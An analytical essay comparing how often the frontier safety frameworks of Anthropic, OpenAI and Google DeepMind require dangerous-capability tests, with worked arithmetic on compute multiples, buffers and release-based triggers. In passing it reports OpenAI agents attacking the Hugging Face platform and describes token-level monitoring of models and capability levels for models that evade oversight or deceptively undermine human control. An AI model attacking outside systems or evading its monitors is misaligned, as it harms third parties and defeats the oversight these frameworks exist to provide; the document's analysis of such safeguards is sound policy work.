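*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The commitment on timing is similarly vague. If a company promises to test when there is a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, others can seldom show that it has broken that promise.

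### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment, with further tests to follow. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. The company therefore tested a model for a dangerous capability well before launch, although no clause required it to do so at a particular size. The article does not say what prompted the assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether tests at each doubling would have revealed the possible danger sooner.

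In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. This matters because, under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls, but the framework contains no detailed standard for them.

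Much of the Preparedness Framework dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. Until it does, version 2 remains in force and OpenAI has no stated interval for reassessing its models. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

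Some of the measures from that summer do affect when OpenAI assesses its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked before continuing. A compute clause has a similar purpose, which is to learn something at a smaller scale before moving to a larger one. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and it chose the stopping point itself.

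OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in use. Automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces, and pass anything worrying to other systems that investigate. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

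OpenAI has gone from testing for misbehaviour occasionally to monitoring for it almost constantly. But this monitoring detects what a model does, while a capability assessment is meant to establish what it could do. A model might become able to design a dangerous virus while training on programming tasks, without doing anything that would trigger an alert.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

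Bu Shuqing describes the guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team responsible for a run writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the first team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

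The reviewer vetoes and the dissenting report are stronger checks than anything in version 2. The vetoes make it harder for the company to overrule a single worried expert, and the report makes it someone's job to disagree. Both also apply at a stage where version 2 relies mostly on forecasts.

The proposal does not fully define an assessment interval. It requires a safety case before a run starts or continues, but neither the company's introduction nor Bu's account gives a multiple or a number of weeks after which the team has to renew the safety case for a run already under way. The team would have to renew it if someone found a new flaw. If the model became much more capable than the team expected, the guidelines, as Bu describes them, rely on the people in charge to notice.

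The safety case also differs from a capability assessment in what it covers. Its three technical parts are the training meant to make the model behave well, the isolation of the systems it runs on, and monitoring. A team would need some idea of the model's capabilities, at least in cybersecurity, to argue that the isolation is strong enough. The model's ability to help with biological weapons is much less relevant to whether a run is under control.

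By November OpenAI had fixed points for reviewing a model, based on the stage it has reached and not on its growth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The review before internal deployment fills a gap in Version 2, which covers models that only staff use if they are agents that substantially advance the frontier. This review would apply to any frontier model that employees are about to use for practical work.

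Within the research stage, a model can grow by any amount between reviews. OpenAI says it evaluates alignment and how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training, but it doesn't say how often. It published all this in a blog post about its current practice, which it can change more easily than a framework that promises a change log.

### A return to measuring growth

In the same month, OpenAI proposed a measure of growth that would have been useful for the old clause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic suggested in 2023 for estimating effective compute. Pachocki gave figures for OpenAI's models on its main evaluation dataset: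 about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest.

Figures like these bring an outsider part of the way to counting doublings. If loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −α, the number of doublings between two models is

$$n = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log_2\left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

Between GPT-4 at 0.91 and a model at 0.80, this gives 3.7 doublings if α is 0.05 and 6.2 if it is 0.03. Both values of α are illustrative. A real answer would require OpenAI's own scaling curve, including an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that dataset.

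Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not propose to bring back a testing interval. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, extends this to "successive capability thresholds", with proof of sufficient safeguards due at each. At the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly check whether people can still monitor the model. A series of such limits would resemble a compute clause, since growth would trigger each new check. It would be stricter in one way, because a developer could not continue training while it waited for the result.

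Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies use different datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so equally spaced limits would become too far apart. Perplexity also doesn't capture chain-of-thought reasoning, which has made models drastically more capable.

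That last weakness is serious for using perplexity to decide when to test, because perplexity would have registered little of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other evaluations, where it could work reasonably well as a warning that a new base model may have abilities nobody has looked for. The proposal has no numbers yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one.

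## Google DeepMind: from every sixfold increase to no stated number

Google DeepMind set the widest interval of the three companies and was the first to drop it. In its May 2024 safety framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither number appears in the February 2025 version. The company now fully assesses a new model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have become materially more capable.

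### The clause in version 1.0

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, dated 17 May 2024, said the company was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". The tests would check whether a model had reached any of seven Critical Capability Levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

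The sixfold increase is presumably measured from the last model tested, but the clause doesn't specify this. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test once it is due.

Google defines effective compute in a footnote as a measure of a foundation model's performance. The measure combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and computation into a single figure using scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow. Google says effective compute has no direct relationship with model size, but estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger.

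Google doesn't show how it reached that estimate, but simple arithmetic gives the same range. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer increases both by the same factor *s*, and better algorithms contribute a factor *a*, then

$$s^2 \times a = 6$$

With no algorithmic progress, *s* is the square root of six, or about 2.45. If better algorithms contribute a factor of 1.5, *s* is exactly 2.

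Doubling a model's size sounds like a modest step, so the interval may seem shorter than it is. Size is also a poor guide to when a test is due. A developer could increase effective compute sixfold without changing the model's size, by using four times as much data and making its algorithms 50% more efficient.

### What "3 months of fine-tuning progress" measures

Google could have written "every three months", as Anthropic did in 2023. By counting progress instead, it left room for two readings.

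On one reading, the three-month interval counts only time spent fine-tuning the model. If Google released a model and then did not fine-tune it for a year, no further test would be due, whereas a rule based on calendar months would require four.

On the other reading, the unit is the amount of improvement that three months of fine-tuning normally achieves. If a new technique produced that much improvement in two weeks, a test would be due then. Unlike a calendar rule, this would bring tests forward when research speeds up.

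It would also require a reference rate of progress, and Google gave none. Suppose that in early 2024 fine-tuning raised a model's score on some coding test by two points a month, so that three months of progress meant six points. A year later, a team gains six points in a single month. At the 2024 rate, that is three months of progress and a reassessment is due immediately, but at the team's current rate it is only one month. If the reference rate is always the current one, three months of progress always takes three calendar months.

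The simplest explanation is that Google meant three calendar months for any model under active development and worded this loosely. Five months later, Anthropic used a similar phrase, "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, but specified that it would measure this in calendar time.

Better prompts and agent software don't count as fine-tuning, so the clause as worded would not call for a new test when somebody invented them. Google partly covered this elsewhere by defining a model's capabilities to include whatever it could do after "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding, so the testers had to allow for likely improvements in advance. An improvement that nobody foresaw would not be covered until the next test.

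### Early warning evaluations and the equal buffer

Google planned to use early warning evaluations to detect when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level. A model should meet the "pass" condition of these tests some way before it reaches the level, so a pass is a warning. Google promised an "adequate safety buffer" in the main text to cover the gap between rounds of testing, and specified the buffer's size in a footnote. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it was within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the level.

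The buffer is therefore the same size as the interval. Let *L* be the effective compute at which a model reaches the Critical Capability Level. The latest point at which the alarm should go off is *L*/6. In the worst case, Google tests a model just before that point and it doesn't pass. The next test falls due after another sixfold increase, at

$$6 \times \frac{L}{6} = L$$

which is the level itself. Suppose the level is at 600 units and the alarm goes off at 100. A model tested at 99 gives no warning, and its next test is due at 594. It then needs to grow by only 1% to reach the level, while a thorough round of testing appears to take weeks.

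Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer left room for growth by a factor of 1.5 in the same situation. To have as much room, Google would need its alarm to go off at one-ninth of the level, or about 67 units in this example.

The typical case is better. The last test before the alarm point could have come anywhere in the sixfold stretch below it. If every position in that stretch is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the median model can still grow by a factor of about 2.4 when the next test falls due. The chance of having less room than Anthropic's worst case is

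$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 6} \approx 0.23$$

or a little under one in four.

The word "confident" also adds some room. Nobody can predict exactly when a model will pass a test, so a team that wants to be confident of a warning by 100 units has to design tests that the model will probably pass earlier. If the team's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, it should aim for about 67 units, which would restore the missing room on average. Google did not publish an estimate of this uncertainty.

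The two limits can also combine. Between one test and the next, a model could grow almost sixfold in effective compute *and* receive almost three months of fine-tuning without reaching either limit. Anthropic's informal estimate in 2024 was that post-training enhancements were worth a factor of three a year, or about 1.3 in three months. On that estimate, total growth between tests could approach

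$$6 \times 1.3 \approx 7.9$$

using the unrounded value of 1.316. A warning that comes exactly sixfold early would then be too late. The model tested at 99 units could have the abilities of one at about 780 before another test was due.

Such an overshoot is mainly a security risk. Google planned to have appropriate protection against theft in place before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, and appropriate safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model passes the level unnoticed during training, Google can still catch it with a test before release, but until then the weights may have had weaker protection against theft than the framework calls for.

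If a model passed the early warning evaluations before the protections were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or introduce "additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol is a more precise early warning evaluation. This is sensible if the original test is crude and triggers too early, but it is open to the same suspicion as the provision in Anthropic's 2023 policy under which the company could decide that its own warning was too cautious.

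### The case against the clause, and its defence

An ability could emerge entirely between two tests separated by a sixfold increase in compute. The early response to OpenAI's framework suggested that in-context learning emerged over a fivefold increase. If so, the chance that the whole change would fall between two tests is only about 10%, again assuming that every position on a logarithmic scale is equally likely. The chance is higher for abilities that emerge faster, at about 60% for one that emerges over a twofold increase.

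Infrequent testing need not be dangerous if a developer compensates with a larger buffer, so that the tests give warning earlier. But a larger buffer requires better forecasts. If the buffer has to cover a sixfold increase, testers must know what a model's current scores imply about a much stronger model. Google's plan depended on being confident about this, and Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it did not have that confidence.

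Google's wording was also weaker than Anthropic's, since Google was "aiming" to evaluate its models while Anthropic wrote that it "will". If Google had tested a model only after eightfold growth, it would have missed its target but not broken a promise. The framework did not require Google to publish the test dates or report whether it had met the target.

Google had some grounds for its caution. It called the framework exploratory, based it on preliminary research and expected it to change substantially. An honest aim can be better than a firm promise that a company later has to abandon, if outsiders can see whether the company meets the aim, but Google gave them no way to do so.

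It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind ever applied these intervals. Google aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, and replaced it on 4 February 2025, after 263 days. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced the new version, reports that the company had already implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, but doesn't mention whether those evaluations kept to the intervals.

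### Both numbers disappear in February 2025

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) contains neither the sixfold increase nor the three months of fine-tuning. The company wrote that it intended to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models regularly". It also intended to evaluate any of these models that could show "an exceptional increase in capabilities" over earlier ones. Where appropriate, it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

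"Intend" is about as firm as "aiming", but what Google intended to do became much less definite. "Regularly" could mean every month or every two years. Google would also need to do some testing to know that a gain was exceptional, and OpenAI's later rule for small updates likewise depends on some testing. An improvement can also be large enough to matter without being exceptional, particularly if the previous model was already close to a threshold.

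The new clause also covers fewer models. In 2024 Google aimed to evaluate "our models", which could include small ones, although the framework was about frontier models. Version 2.0 limits the regular tests to the most powerful models.

Google kept the early warning evaluations and replaced the "pass" condition with an "alert threshold". As before, the threshold flags that a model may reach a critical level "before the evaluations are run again". Whoever sets it therefore needs to know how much the model could grow before the next round. If that growth is a factor of *g*, the threshold can be no higher than

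$$A = \frac{L}{g}$$

In version 1.0, *g* was six, so readers could estimate where the threshold should be. Version 2.0 gives no value for *g*, so they can't tell whether the threshold is low enough to give timely warning. A company that tests twice as often can safely set a higher threshold, but only if it keeps to that schedule.

Under version 2.0, Google "may" run the evaluations more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. This requires someone to notice that progress has sped up and decide to act, whereas a fixed multiple of effective compute would have brought tests forward automatically.

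### No reason for the removal

Google explained other changes in version 2.0 but not the removal of the interval. It used one footnote to explain why it replaced the old deployment levels with a single process for safeguards. It said in another that it removed autonomy as a separate area of risk mainly because its new section on deceptive alignment (models deliberately undermining human control) covered most of the danger. The blog post lists the key updates as security recommendations, the new process for safeguards and the approach to deceptive alignment, and does not mention the interval.

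The list of changes at the end of version 2.0 does not mention the interval's removal either. It gives the date of version 1.0 and records the correction of a broken link in March 2025, so a reader could discover the removal only by comparing the two texts. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an archived copy in a collection of AI governance documents, still has the original clause and marks the framework as defunct.

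Google may have had good reasons to drop the sixfold clause, but replacing it with "regularly" did not solve the clause's problems. Effective compute was hard to measure, and developers were getting more of their gains from post-training, which the clause did not cover. Those problems would have justified a different metric or a shorter limit in months.

Google DeepMind kept the principle it had announced with the first framework, that tests should give notice before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). It applies this principle through an alert threshold set with the next round of testing in mind, which does not commit the company to any particular frequency.

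### Version 3.0 ties assessments to releases

The third version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (22 September 2025), is more definite about when Google assesses a model. Google says it conducts a risk assessment "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". Until it retires that model or deploys a more capable one, it also assesses later versions that have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

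"We conduct" is firmer than "we intend to". Releases are public, so an outsider can expect an assessment for each new frontier model, which is an improvement on "regularly".

Google also justified its new trigger by saying that a material change in capability may alter a model's risks or undermine the argument that those risks are acceptable. This explains why a company should reassess a model that has improved, but not why it should wait for a release to do so, which is also the weakness of OpenAI's rule.

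To find out whether a later version has improved enough to need a risk assessment, Google runs general evaluations of areas such as coding and reasoning, including automated benchmarks. It may do this at the end of a pretraining or post-training run, for example. The process is similar to Anthropic's preliminary assessment of 2024, but without the fourfold or six-month threshold that would have forced a decision.

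The steps of a risk assessment "do not need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". This allows Google to release a small model based on tests it ran on a larger one. If the larger model is well below a threshold, a small model that is weaker in every way that matters should be too. This inference is less safe for a small model with special training in, say, biology. Test results can also go out of date as elicitation improves.

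One threshold in version 3.0 doesn't fit a schedule of tests before release. Google redefined its lower level for automated research so that a model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. Version 2.0 required only that a model *could* be used that way. A test before release cannot show that this has already happened, and the speed-up might take months to appear. Google wrote that it may judge this level from its own research progress as well as from tests. It also argued that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into using AI for research than Google does, which makes its own experience a reasonable guide.

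*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the more detailed account of risk assessment as one of the main improvements in version 3.0 and does not mention the old interval.

### A second condition in version 3.1

Google made the rule more precise again on 17 April 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls the full round of tests a critical capability assessment and requires it "prior to" the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Version 3.0 had required an assessment "for" that deployment, which left some doubt about whether it had to come first. (A footnote allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate governance body accepts the risk.)

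Google's glossary defines two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new pretraining run therefore produces a new model, which needs an assessment before release if it is at the frontier, even if effective compute has only doubled. This makes the current rule stricter than the sixfold clause before release, but it is looser during training, when effective compute can grow by any factor without requiring an assessment.

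Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, a later version of a model needed a new risk assessment if its performance had materially increased. Now Google must also believe that the increase could undermine the justification for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Suppose Google assesses and releases model A, then trains it further to produce A2. Google compares A2 with A in a "material capability change assessment", which draws on the model's size, its origin, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. If A2 is only slightly better, Google can release it without a full assessment. If A2 is much better, Google may run light versions of the early warning evaluations. If these confirm that A2 is still below the thresholds, Google can conclude that the old justification holds and skip the full assessment.

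The next version, A3, is compared with A rather than A2, because the baseline is the last fully assessed checkpoint. Small improvements therefore add up, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 policy.

However, the comparison starts from general abilities, and a model could gain a narrow dangerous skill while its general scores hardly change. Light versions of the early warning evaluations would be the natural safeguard, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

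The wording of the four versions compares as follows:

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "are aiming to evaluate" | "intend to evaluate" | "conduct" | "conduct" |
| Main occasion for testing | Every sixfold increase in effective compute | "regularly" | First external deployment of a new model | Before the first external deployment of a new model |
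| Further occasions | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | An "exceptional increase in capabilities" | New capabilities or a "material increase in performance" | The same, if the gain could also undermine the case that risks are acceptable |
| When the warning should come | Sixfold growth or three months of fine-tuning before the critical level, at the latest | Early enough to allow for growth before the next tests | Early enough to allow for growth before the next assessment | "marginally earlier" than the critical level |
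| Tests during training | Due after sixfold growth | "where appropriate" | At "various moments" in development | "as appropriate", on various checkpoints |

The glossary's definition of alert thresholds uses the phrase "marginally earlier", which is hard to reconcile with the sixfold margin of 2024. Under that definition, the thresholds are still meant to allow for a model that reaches a critical level before the next assessment. A marginal lead can do that only if assessments are frequent or growth is slow. Google may not have meant to shrink the buffer, since the main text still requires an "adequate" one, but it no longer says how large the buffer should be.

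Google also changed how it may respond to an alert. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was still far from the critical level, the response plan could include extra ways of detecting when it needed stronger protections. In version 3.1, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold, provided the risks remain acceptable. Raising the threshold after an alert is reasonable when better evidence shows that the danger is distant, but Google is not required to publish the change.

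Version 3.1 was probably still current in the autumn of 2026. The higher security level and new tiers that Rijo reported in September match the changes Google listed in April, so the article most likely describes version 3.1, not a later revision.

### Whether Tracked Capability Levels bring tests forward

The main addition in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level, a threshold for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google set two. A model reaches the first if the help it gives people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the second if it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

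In an update to their post, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new levels would help the company to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly explains that the levels trigger a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. "Sooner" means at a lower level of capability. The main occasion for a full assessment is still the first external release, and the new levels don't change when that happens.

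Tracked levels could indirectly cause some tests to happen earlier. For example, an updated model may have crossed the tracked level for biological weapons while still being far below the critical level. Under version 3.0, Google could have concluded that the model's risks remained acceptable, but under version 3.1, crossing the tracked level could undermine the old justification and so require a new assessment. Google would first have to notice the possible change, which depends on the general benchmarks and the optional light tests.

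Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. It uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but it does not commit to an alert that would trigger before the model reaches that level.

This matters most for stealth and situational awareness, because the new tracked level has nearly the same definition as the lower of the two *critical* levels for deceptive alignment in version 2.0. By reclassifying this ability, Google removed it from the thresholds that have alerts. However, the critical levels for misalignment in version 3.0 were only illustrative and had no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The tracked level has such criteria, so the change made the framework stronger overall in this area.

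Google also commits that, once a model reaches the stealth level, it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment. This is the only recurring assessment duty in version 3.1 that does not depend on a new release or a gain in capability. The assessments examine how much risk remains after safeguards, and they must take account of high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. They could detect a failing safeguard or a new pattern of behaviour even if the model had not changed. Google does not specify how often it will do them.

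Google's framework sets a date for assessing a model only by reference to its external release, so models that only Google's staff use have no fixed date. Before a high-risk internal deployment, Google has to review the remaining risk of any model that has reached a tracked or critical level for machine learning research or misalignment. But it needs an assessment to know that a model has reached one of those levels. A model could therefore automate research inside the company for months before its release without being assessed, unless Google chooses to assess it earlier.

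### What the Gemini releases show about timing

Google's documents for individual models give much more detail about test results than about the timing of the tests. The earliest dispute was about publication. Fortune reported that AI governance experts had criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without documents on its safety evaluations, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international meetings. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It then published a six-page model card, which one expert called "meager", and said that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version of the model family was available.

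Google may well have finished the tests before it released the model, but because it published the document late, outsiders had no evidence of this while customers were already using the model. Google had promised only "regular" evaluations in Version 2.0, which was in force at the time, so outsiders had no numerical interval to check the release against either.

For the next generation, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* states that the company conducted a structured risk assessment in line with the third version of the framework. This ties the assessment to the release of a new model, as the framework requires, rather than to an amount of growth since the last one.

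Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies, and reports that the upgraded model's safety evaluation results were consistent with its predecessor's. These evaluations were automated tests of things like tone and unjustified refusals, which Google ran on the new model. They don't show that Google reused old results for the dangerous capabilities covered by the framework.

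Some evidence suggests that Google DeepMind reassessed those capabilities. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, Google's card disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and indicated greater cyber capabilities than its predecessor. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The date of that assessment therefore matters most after an alert, but the framework doesn't require Google to set one.

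The next major model did come closer to the threshold. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, runs to 217 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's finding of a "significant step up in capability" in the areas the framework covers. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and information about biological weapons. It said the same of the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and it introduced new safeguards in response.

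If the summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card is accurate, the cyber alert worked roughly as Google intended, since it went off at least one major release before the company had to take the critical level seriously. This one case doesn't show how large the margin was. Measuring it would require an estimate of how much the models grew between the alert and Argon, the kind of figure the sixfold clause was based on.

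Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reflects the changes in version 3.1. Google assessed critical and tracked levels separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for loss of control. It added a broader study of how far AI had automated the company's own research. The study found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI was automating some parts with humans still involved. Because the study covers Google's actual research, it can address the threshold that depends on what a model *has* done, which tests on a new model cannot.

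Google wrote that it had expanded its reporting because frontier models' capabilities were advancing quickly. thezvi welcomed the longer report but found it frustrating, since he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He saw the industry moving towards running many tests and then making an overall judgement. In his view this works only when a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules. He thought all three companies' practical decisions had been reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

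## The clauses compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have together published fifteen versions of their frameworks, six of which contain a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic replaced the last of these six, its version 2.2, in February 2026. The only recurring interval still in force is Anthropic's three to six months between Risk Reports.

### Every version in one table

The last column compares only the timing in each version with that in the same company's previous version. "Dropped" means the company removed a number without replacing it.

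| Version | Compute clause | Time clause | Safety buffer | Models covered | Deadline | Verb | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold | Three months | Sixfold | Its models, including those in training | None | "will conduct" | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold, on risk-relevant tests | Six months | No figure | New and existing models | "ideally" about a month | "will routinely test" | Time clause loosened, buffer dropped, compute clause reworded, deadline tightened |
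| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | None |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | None | Risk Report every three to six months | No figure | Public models and riskier internal ones | 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model | "will publish" | Compute clause dropped, time clause loosened |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Same | Same | New baseline for internal models | Same | Same | Reworded |
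| Anthropic 3.2 (April 2026) | None | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | None |
| Anthropic 3.3 (May 2026) | None | Same | Same | Fewer models need an analysis between reports | Same | Same | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Same, but a report may be up to 30 days out of date | Same | Same | Same | Same | Loosened |
| OpenAI beta (December 2023) | Twofold | None | No figure | Models before, during and after training | None | "will be running" | First version |
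| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | None | None | No figure | Deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold | Before deployment | "undergoes" | Compute clause dropped, deadline tightened |
| Google 1.0 (May 2024) | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold or three months | "our models" | None | "are aiming to" | First version |
| Google 2.0 (February 2025) | None | "regularly" | No figure | Most powerful frontier models | None | "intend to" | Both clauses and buffer dropped |
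| Google 3.0 (September 2025) | None | None | No figure | New frontier models and much improved versions | At first external release | "conduct" | Tightened |
| Google 3.1 (April 2026) | None | None | No figure | Same, but fewer improved versions | Before first external release | "conduct" | Deadline tightened, coverage loosened |

OpenAI's first entry depends slightly on which of its texts one reads. In a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises to evaluate all frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Under that wording, a run that grows eightfold in effective compute needs several rounds of tests. The framework left open whether such a run needs more than one.

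### Changes that could count either way

Anthropic loosened its time clause when it changed the interval from three months to six, but it wanted the extra time for better tests, which can make up for a longer wait. One can estimate how much better the tests have to be.

Let *e* again be the factor in effective compute by which weak elicitation delays a warning. If models improve by a factor *G* each year, waiting three more months costs a factor of *G* to the power of a quarter. The longer interval is worth it only if

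$$e > G^{1/4}$$

Anthropic's 2024 figures put *G* at about 12 from computation and algorithms alone, and about 35 with post-training enhancements included. The right-hand side is then 1.9 or 2.4. If *G* is 35, the thorough test has to detect the capability at less than half the effective compute at which the rushed test would.

That is possible. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that evaluations without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate a model's capabilities, and Anthropic's rushed evaluations had lacked two basic techniques. But both techniques take little effort, and Anthropic could probably have added them without doubling the interval. The extra three months are justified only if they allow improvements that take longer to develop. Anthropic published nothing that would let a reader estimate *e*, so I would not assume that they did.

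Anthropic's version 3.0 also has a six-month limit, but it applies to publications, not tests. Outsiders can check a publication date much more easily than an internal test, so the limit improves transparency, but it doesn't require Anthropic to test more often.

The rules that tie tests to releases are harder to classify. OpenAI published results for six releases in the sixteen months between its first and second frameworks. If effective compute had grown steadily at twelvefold a year, the twofold clause would have required only four tests in that time. So a company that releases models often may test more often under a release rule than under a compute multiple. But a release rule doesn't require early tests, and staff can use a powerful model for months before its release. The table therefore lists OpenAI's compute clause as dropped but doesn't describe the whole commitment as looser.

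Google's version 3.0 counts as tightened only because version 2.0 was so vague.

### How often each multiple calls for a test

Suppose a developer's models grow a hundredfold in effective compute, starting from one that it has just tested. With a multiple *k*, the number of tests due along the way is the whole-number part of

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln k}$$

which gives six tests for a twofold clause, three for a fourfold clause and two for a sixfold clause. With either the twofold or the fourfold clause, the last test comes at 64 times the starting point, so the final model is only about 1.6 times larger than the last one tested. With the sixfold clause the last test comes at 36 times, which leaves a factor of 2.8.

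The formula *t* = 12 ln *k* / ln *g* turns each multiple into months, where *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute:

| Multiple | Tests on the way to a hundredfold increase | Months at 12-fold a year | Months at 9-fold a year | Months at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold (Google) | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

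The 12-fold rate is Anthropic's 2024 estimate for computation and algorithms together. The other two are illustrative rates from its 2026 policy, so they show how much the dates depend on the rate, not when tests would have fallen due.

Anthropic and Google also had time clauses. The compute limit comes before a limit of *m* months only if yearly growth exceeds

$$g = k^{12/m}$$

Fourfold growth every six months, the limits in Anthropic's 2024 clause, is 16-fold growth a year. Fourfold growth every three months, the limits in its 2023 clause, is 256-fold a year. The limits in Google's 2024 clause work out to 1,296-fold a year, if three months of fine-tuning progress means three calendar months.

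At 9-fold or 12-fold growth, the time limit would have come first under all three clauses. At 81-fold growth, the fourfold limit would have come first under Anthropic's 2024 clause, after 3.8 months, but the three-month limits would still have come first under the other two.

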